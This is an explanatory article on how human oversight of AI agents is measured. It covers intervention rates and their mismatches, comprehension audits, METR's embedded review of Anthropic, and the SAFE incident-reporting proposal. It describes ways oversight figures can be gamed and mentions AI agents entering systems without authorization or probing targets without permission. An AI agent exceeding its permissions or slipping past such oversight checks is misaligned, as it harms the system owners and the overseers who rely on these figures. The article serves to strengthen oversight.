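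There appears to be no agreed standard for reporting agents' intervention rates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes two related standards, but neither covers how to count interventions. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies that a company has processes for managing AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence and access.

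### Stating what a comparison assumes

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* proposes an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before operating data can support a comparison. The evaluator starts with the claim and works out what evidence it needs, rather than starting with whatever is in the logs. The paper lists four kinds of mismatch between data and claim: construct, exposure, domain and capture.

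Suppose a company announces that its new coding agent needs half as many interventions as the old one, 1.2 per session instead of 2.4, but most of the drop came from removing approval prompts. Corrections fell only from 1.0 to 0.9 per session. Readers will probably take the announcement as a claim about reliability. This is a construct mismatch, because the company counted something other than the ability it claimed.

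An exposure mismatch arises when the two counts come from different amounts of work. Sessions averaged four tasks with the old agent and three with the new one, so corrections per task actually rose. A domain mismatch arises when the data and the claim cover different conditions. Users had started giving the new agent harder tasks, and on the old agent's task mix, the new agent would need fewer corrections than the old one did.

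Finally, a capture mismatch is a difference in how events get into the record. Users caught 80% of the old agent's errors but catch only 60% of the new one's because they have come to trust it. Dividing each agent's corrections by the share of its errors that users catch gives the total number of errors it made.

| Measure | Old agent | New agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session | 2.4 | 1.2 | −50% |
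| Corrections per session | 1.0 | 0.9 | −10% |
| Corrections per task | 0.25 | 0.30 | +20% |
| Corrections per task, same task mix | 0.25 | 0.20 | −20% |
| Errors per task, same task mix | 0.31 | 0.33 | +7% |

Every adjustment matters with these invented figures. In a real case, some would change the result little, but a reader can't tell which without the underlying data.

The paper's list of requirements adds a fifth mismatch, governance, which covers who can access the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluator is. The company in the example might have picked a year-old agent as the "old" one because a comparison with its most recent agent would have made the improvement look smaller.

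The paper recommends planning the evaluation before deployment, because a company that never recorded how many tasks each session contained may be unable to reconstruct the number later. Nobody has yet turned the contract into a working procedure, and the paper leaves open how well it transfers from cars to other AI systems. The contract makes a company's claims possible to check, but someone still has to check them, because a company could fill in every part of it with wrong numbers.

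### Other measures of oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. They are concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. An intervention rate covers only part of the oversight that people gave, so it can't measure that gap. Four of the metrics would help:

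| Metric | How the company would collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Software sorts their on-screen activity into categories, such as writing code or reviewing AI output | Misses mental effort and raises privacy concerns |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff answer a survey when they approve, for example, a large training run | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role |
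| Permission lists | The company records which actions its agents may take and what approval each one needs | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Reviews of what oversight missed | Staff sample AI-generated work and record its defects, when someone found them and whether a person had reviewed the work | Companies may define defects and reviews differently |

Permission lists would be among the easiest to produce, since a company that uses agents has already decided what they may do. The lists would also show when an intervention rate had fallen only because agents needed fewer approvals.

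The reviews would take the most effort but also be the most informative. Suppose interventions per task fall by a third. If researchers spend as much time as before reviewing AI output, and fewer defects turn up after the work is in use, the agents have probably improved. If review time has fallen and more defects turn up late, people are probably catching fewer of them. It may take months to tell which has happened, because some defects surface slowly.

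Companies would collect all four metrics themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention, and they suggest that companies hire outsiders to collect the data using standard methods. They also recommend that independent organizations design the surveys and build the time-tracking software.

Designing a good survey is difficult. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of a model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions.

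Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for sensitive metrics and possibly publish only industry-wide figures. Of the four metrics above, they suggest this only for AI use in high-stakes decisions, where the figures could reveal a company's strategy. Other sensitive data might go only to auditors or key government officials. They don't specify which agency would receive the reports or how it would verify them.

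Industry-wide figures may not work well with so few leading companies. If three companies report and the government publishes the average, each can use its own figure to work out the average of the other two. An average can also hide the company that most needs attention. If AI plays a crucial part in 10% of high-stakes decisions at each of four companies and 60% at a fifth, the published average is 20%. The agency would have to act on the individual reports, since the public couldn't identify the problem from the average.

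### Intervening without understanding

Of the measures AI companies have published, Bodkin and colleagues think the intervention rate comes closest to measuring whether staff understand their agents' work. They object that it doesn't distinguish people who understand the code from people who keep asking for changes until the output looks right. A researcher might run an agent's program, paste the error message back and repeat this ten times without reading any code. That counts as ten interventions, while a colleague who reads all the code and finds nothing wrong makes none.

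They also point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of any such measure that would trigger limits on its use of AI. If interventions per session at Anthropic fell from 3.3 to 0.3, outsiders wouldn't know whether the company would treat that as a success or a warning.

Bodkin and colleagues analyzed pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations to find out whether human attention is declining. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other code. Over the same period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. If the 36% and 183% figures apply to the same work, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

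Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had fewer problems, or that reviewers had begun discussing it elsewhere. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use still received a human review, the same share as in early 2024. Reviews fell most sharply for accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. The study can't show how reviewers behave inside AI companies, whose code is private.

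**Comprehension audits.** Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. An outside auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and requires the people responsible to explain it at short notice. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes and is much like a thesis defense. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyze it or answer questions.

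For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer questions about it. The audit requires a deep understanding of the design, code and process, but only good familiarity with the findings. Nobody has to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, which researchers generally don't understand well.

If an audit failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything. Teams could appeal, and companies couldn't use the results to discipline individuals.

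Auditors can't examine everything, so the proposal relies on sampling. If a share f of the company's work would fail, and the auditors pick n pieces at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the work would fail an audit, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding a failure. If 25% would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance. But finding a failure doesn't establish how common failures are, since one failure in 22 audits is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 23%.

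A pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. The larger burden on a company would probably be the time its researchers spend learning what their agents did, along with any delayed releases. The pilot wouldn't include binding pauses, so it wouldn't measure the effect of those delays.

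No company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no gaps in understanding, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the auditors asked the wrong questions. People who understand their work can also miss errors. An engineer may explain a program's design perfectly and still overlook a misplaced minus sign.

The audits could still make intervention data more useful. The pilot would test whether other measures, such as how often people question an agent or change its course, predict gaps in understanding. If so, a company would have reason to investigate a drop in any of these measures.

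### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

Outsiders had much less information in earlier reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The company could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

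Under the new arrangement, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week per person, their work took about 1,100 hours, similar to the auditors' time in Bodkin and colleagues' pilot. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

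METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how often people intervene. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

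METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report still revealed something the public couldn't have discovered. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and saying the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks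 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An evaluator with similar access could run checks that are impossible with only a published average. They could recalculate an intervention rate under a different definition, recheck a sample of the sessions that the company counted as unassisted, and use interviews to find out whether managers had told staff to step in less.

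*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this would let outside scientists judge the evaluators too and make it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. Six weeks later, a METR report showed how difficult it is to publish evidence when a company can redact the report.

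Intervention data may be easier to publish than evidence about training, because a competitor would learn little about building a better agent from the number of times people corrected one. The mix of tasks is more sensitive because it shows what the company is working on, but reporting it in broad categories could hide the details.

An outside evaluator may also hesitate to criticize a company that can end its access. Bodkin and colleagues warn about this risk and suggest mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor.

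### Incident reports on the aviation model

Another approach is to collect detailed reports of individual failures. In August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as a way for companies to learn confidentially from security incidents and near misses.

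Members would have to report when an AI system got into someone else's system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the proposed deadlines as four business days for a confidential first report, 30 days for a public account where appropriate, and 90 days for an update on repairs.

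Companies would also have to preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls, permissions and, according to TinyFish, human approvals. Investigators could then find out whether a person had approved the harmful action and what the prompt had shown them, which an intervention rate does not record.

Incident reports can't replace the intervention rate, however, because they don't include how much the agents were used, and companies with attentive supervisors will report more near misses. They also leave out ordinary failures, such as an agent misreading a request and wasting a week's work.

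The plan follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In an article on CircleID, a pilot explains why that system works. Pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, instead of to the aviation regulator. NASA protects their identities, and those who report promptly get limited immunity for unintentional violations.

SAFE's draft offers confidentiality but no formal legal protection to companies that report. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to join. But agreeing with a draft commits a company to little, and one whose agent has just broken into a customer's system may be less willing to report it once its lawyers review the report.

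The White House's framework for advanced AI had no process for public incident reporting when officials presented it to companies in August, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

### Data collected by users

Users can gather intervention data without a company's cooperation. Tesla owners report their drives with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision, to a volunteer project called the Tesla FSD Community Tracker. The tracker publishes miles per disengagement for each software version, with a separate figure for critical disengagements. California's disengagement reports didn't cover driver-assistance systems of this kind.

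The tracker's main advantage is that Tesla doesn't control it. But owners choose whether to take part, and may forget to log uneventful drives. Suppose a car has one critical disengagement every 1,000 miles. If owners log every drive with a critical disengagement but only half of the others, the tracker will show one about every 500 miles. If a new app makes logging easier and owners start to log 90% of uneventful drives, the figure will rise to about 900 miles even though the car hasn't changed.

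Other biases make the system look better. Enthusiasts may be more willing to excuse a mistake, and may avoid using the system on streets where it has done badly. Each owner also decides which disengagements were critical. Because the biases push the published figure in both directions, readers can't correct it by a simple percentage.

Comparing versions is safer than relying on a single figure, but only if the same kinds of people report on both. Owners who get an update first may be unusually enthusiastic, or may seek out situations the previous version couldn't handle. A better test would follow the same owners on the same commutes before and after an update.

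Coding agents are better suited to this kind of project. A small program on the user's computer could record every task and interruption automatically, so users couldn't forget to log a session. Volunteers would still be unrepresentative, and many companies wouldn't let their employees share sessions that contain confidential code. The program could instead send only counts, task categories and software versions, but then nobody could recheck why a user had intervened.

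### What a usable report would contain

A good report would let readers repeat a comparison with different choices. A company could publish most of the fields below without revealing how it builds its agents, and show the rest to an outside evaluator.

The hardest field to fill in is the level at which the company would act. If the company promised to pause when the intervention rate fell too low, staff could avoid the pause by intervening needlessly. A limit on missed errors or failed comprehension audits would be harder to evade, as long as someone outside the company checked the results.

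| Field | What the company reports | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the figure is meant to show reliability, labor or safety | Treating fewer clicks as proof of a safer agent |
| Events | Separate counts of approvals, questions, interruptions, takeovers, repairs and automated blocks | Crediting the agent when the company has only removed prompts |
| Exposure | Tasks, steps and agent hours in which someone could have intervened | Lowering the rate by including unsupervised work |
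| Task mix | Number of tasks by type and estimated human time, including those with no intervention | Mistaking easier work for a better agent |
| Outcomes | Successes with and without help, failures and abandoned tasks | Counting an unnoticed failure as independent work |
| Version and settings | Model, software, permissions and dates | Mixing several agents into one average |
| Supervisors | Their number, experience and instructions, and how many agents each one watched | Mistaking a change in staff for a change in the agent |
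| Missed errors | Results from planted errors or second reviews | Mistaking inattention for reliability |
| Later repairs | Faults found after delivery, up to a fixed cutoff | Making recent work look better than older work |
| Severity | A separate count for each level of harm | Hiding a deleted database among corrected typos |
| Human time | Minutes spent helping, watching and repairing | Treating a click like an hour of debugging |
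| Uncertainty | Raw counts, and an interval that allows for clustering | Mistaking chance for progress |
| Outside check | Who checked the figures, what they saw and what the company withheld | Relying on the company's word alone |
| Action level | The result that would make the company restrict its agents | Publishing a warning sign that nobody has to act on |
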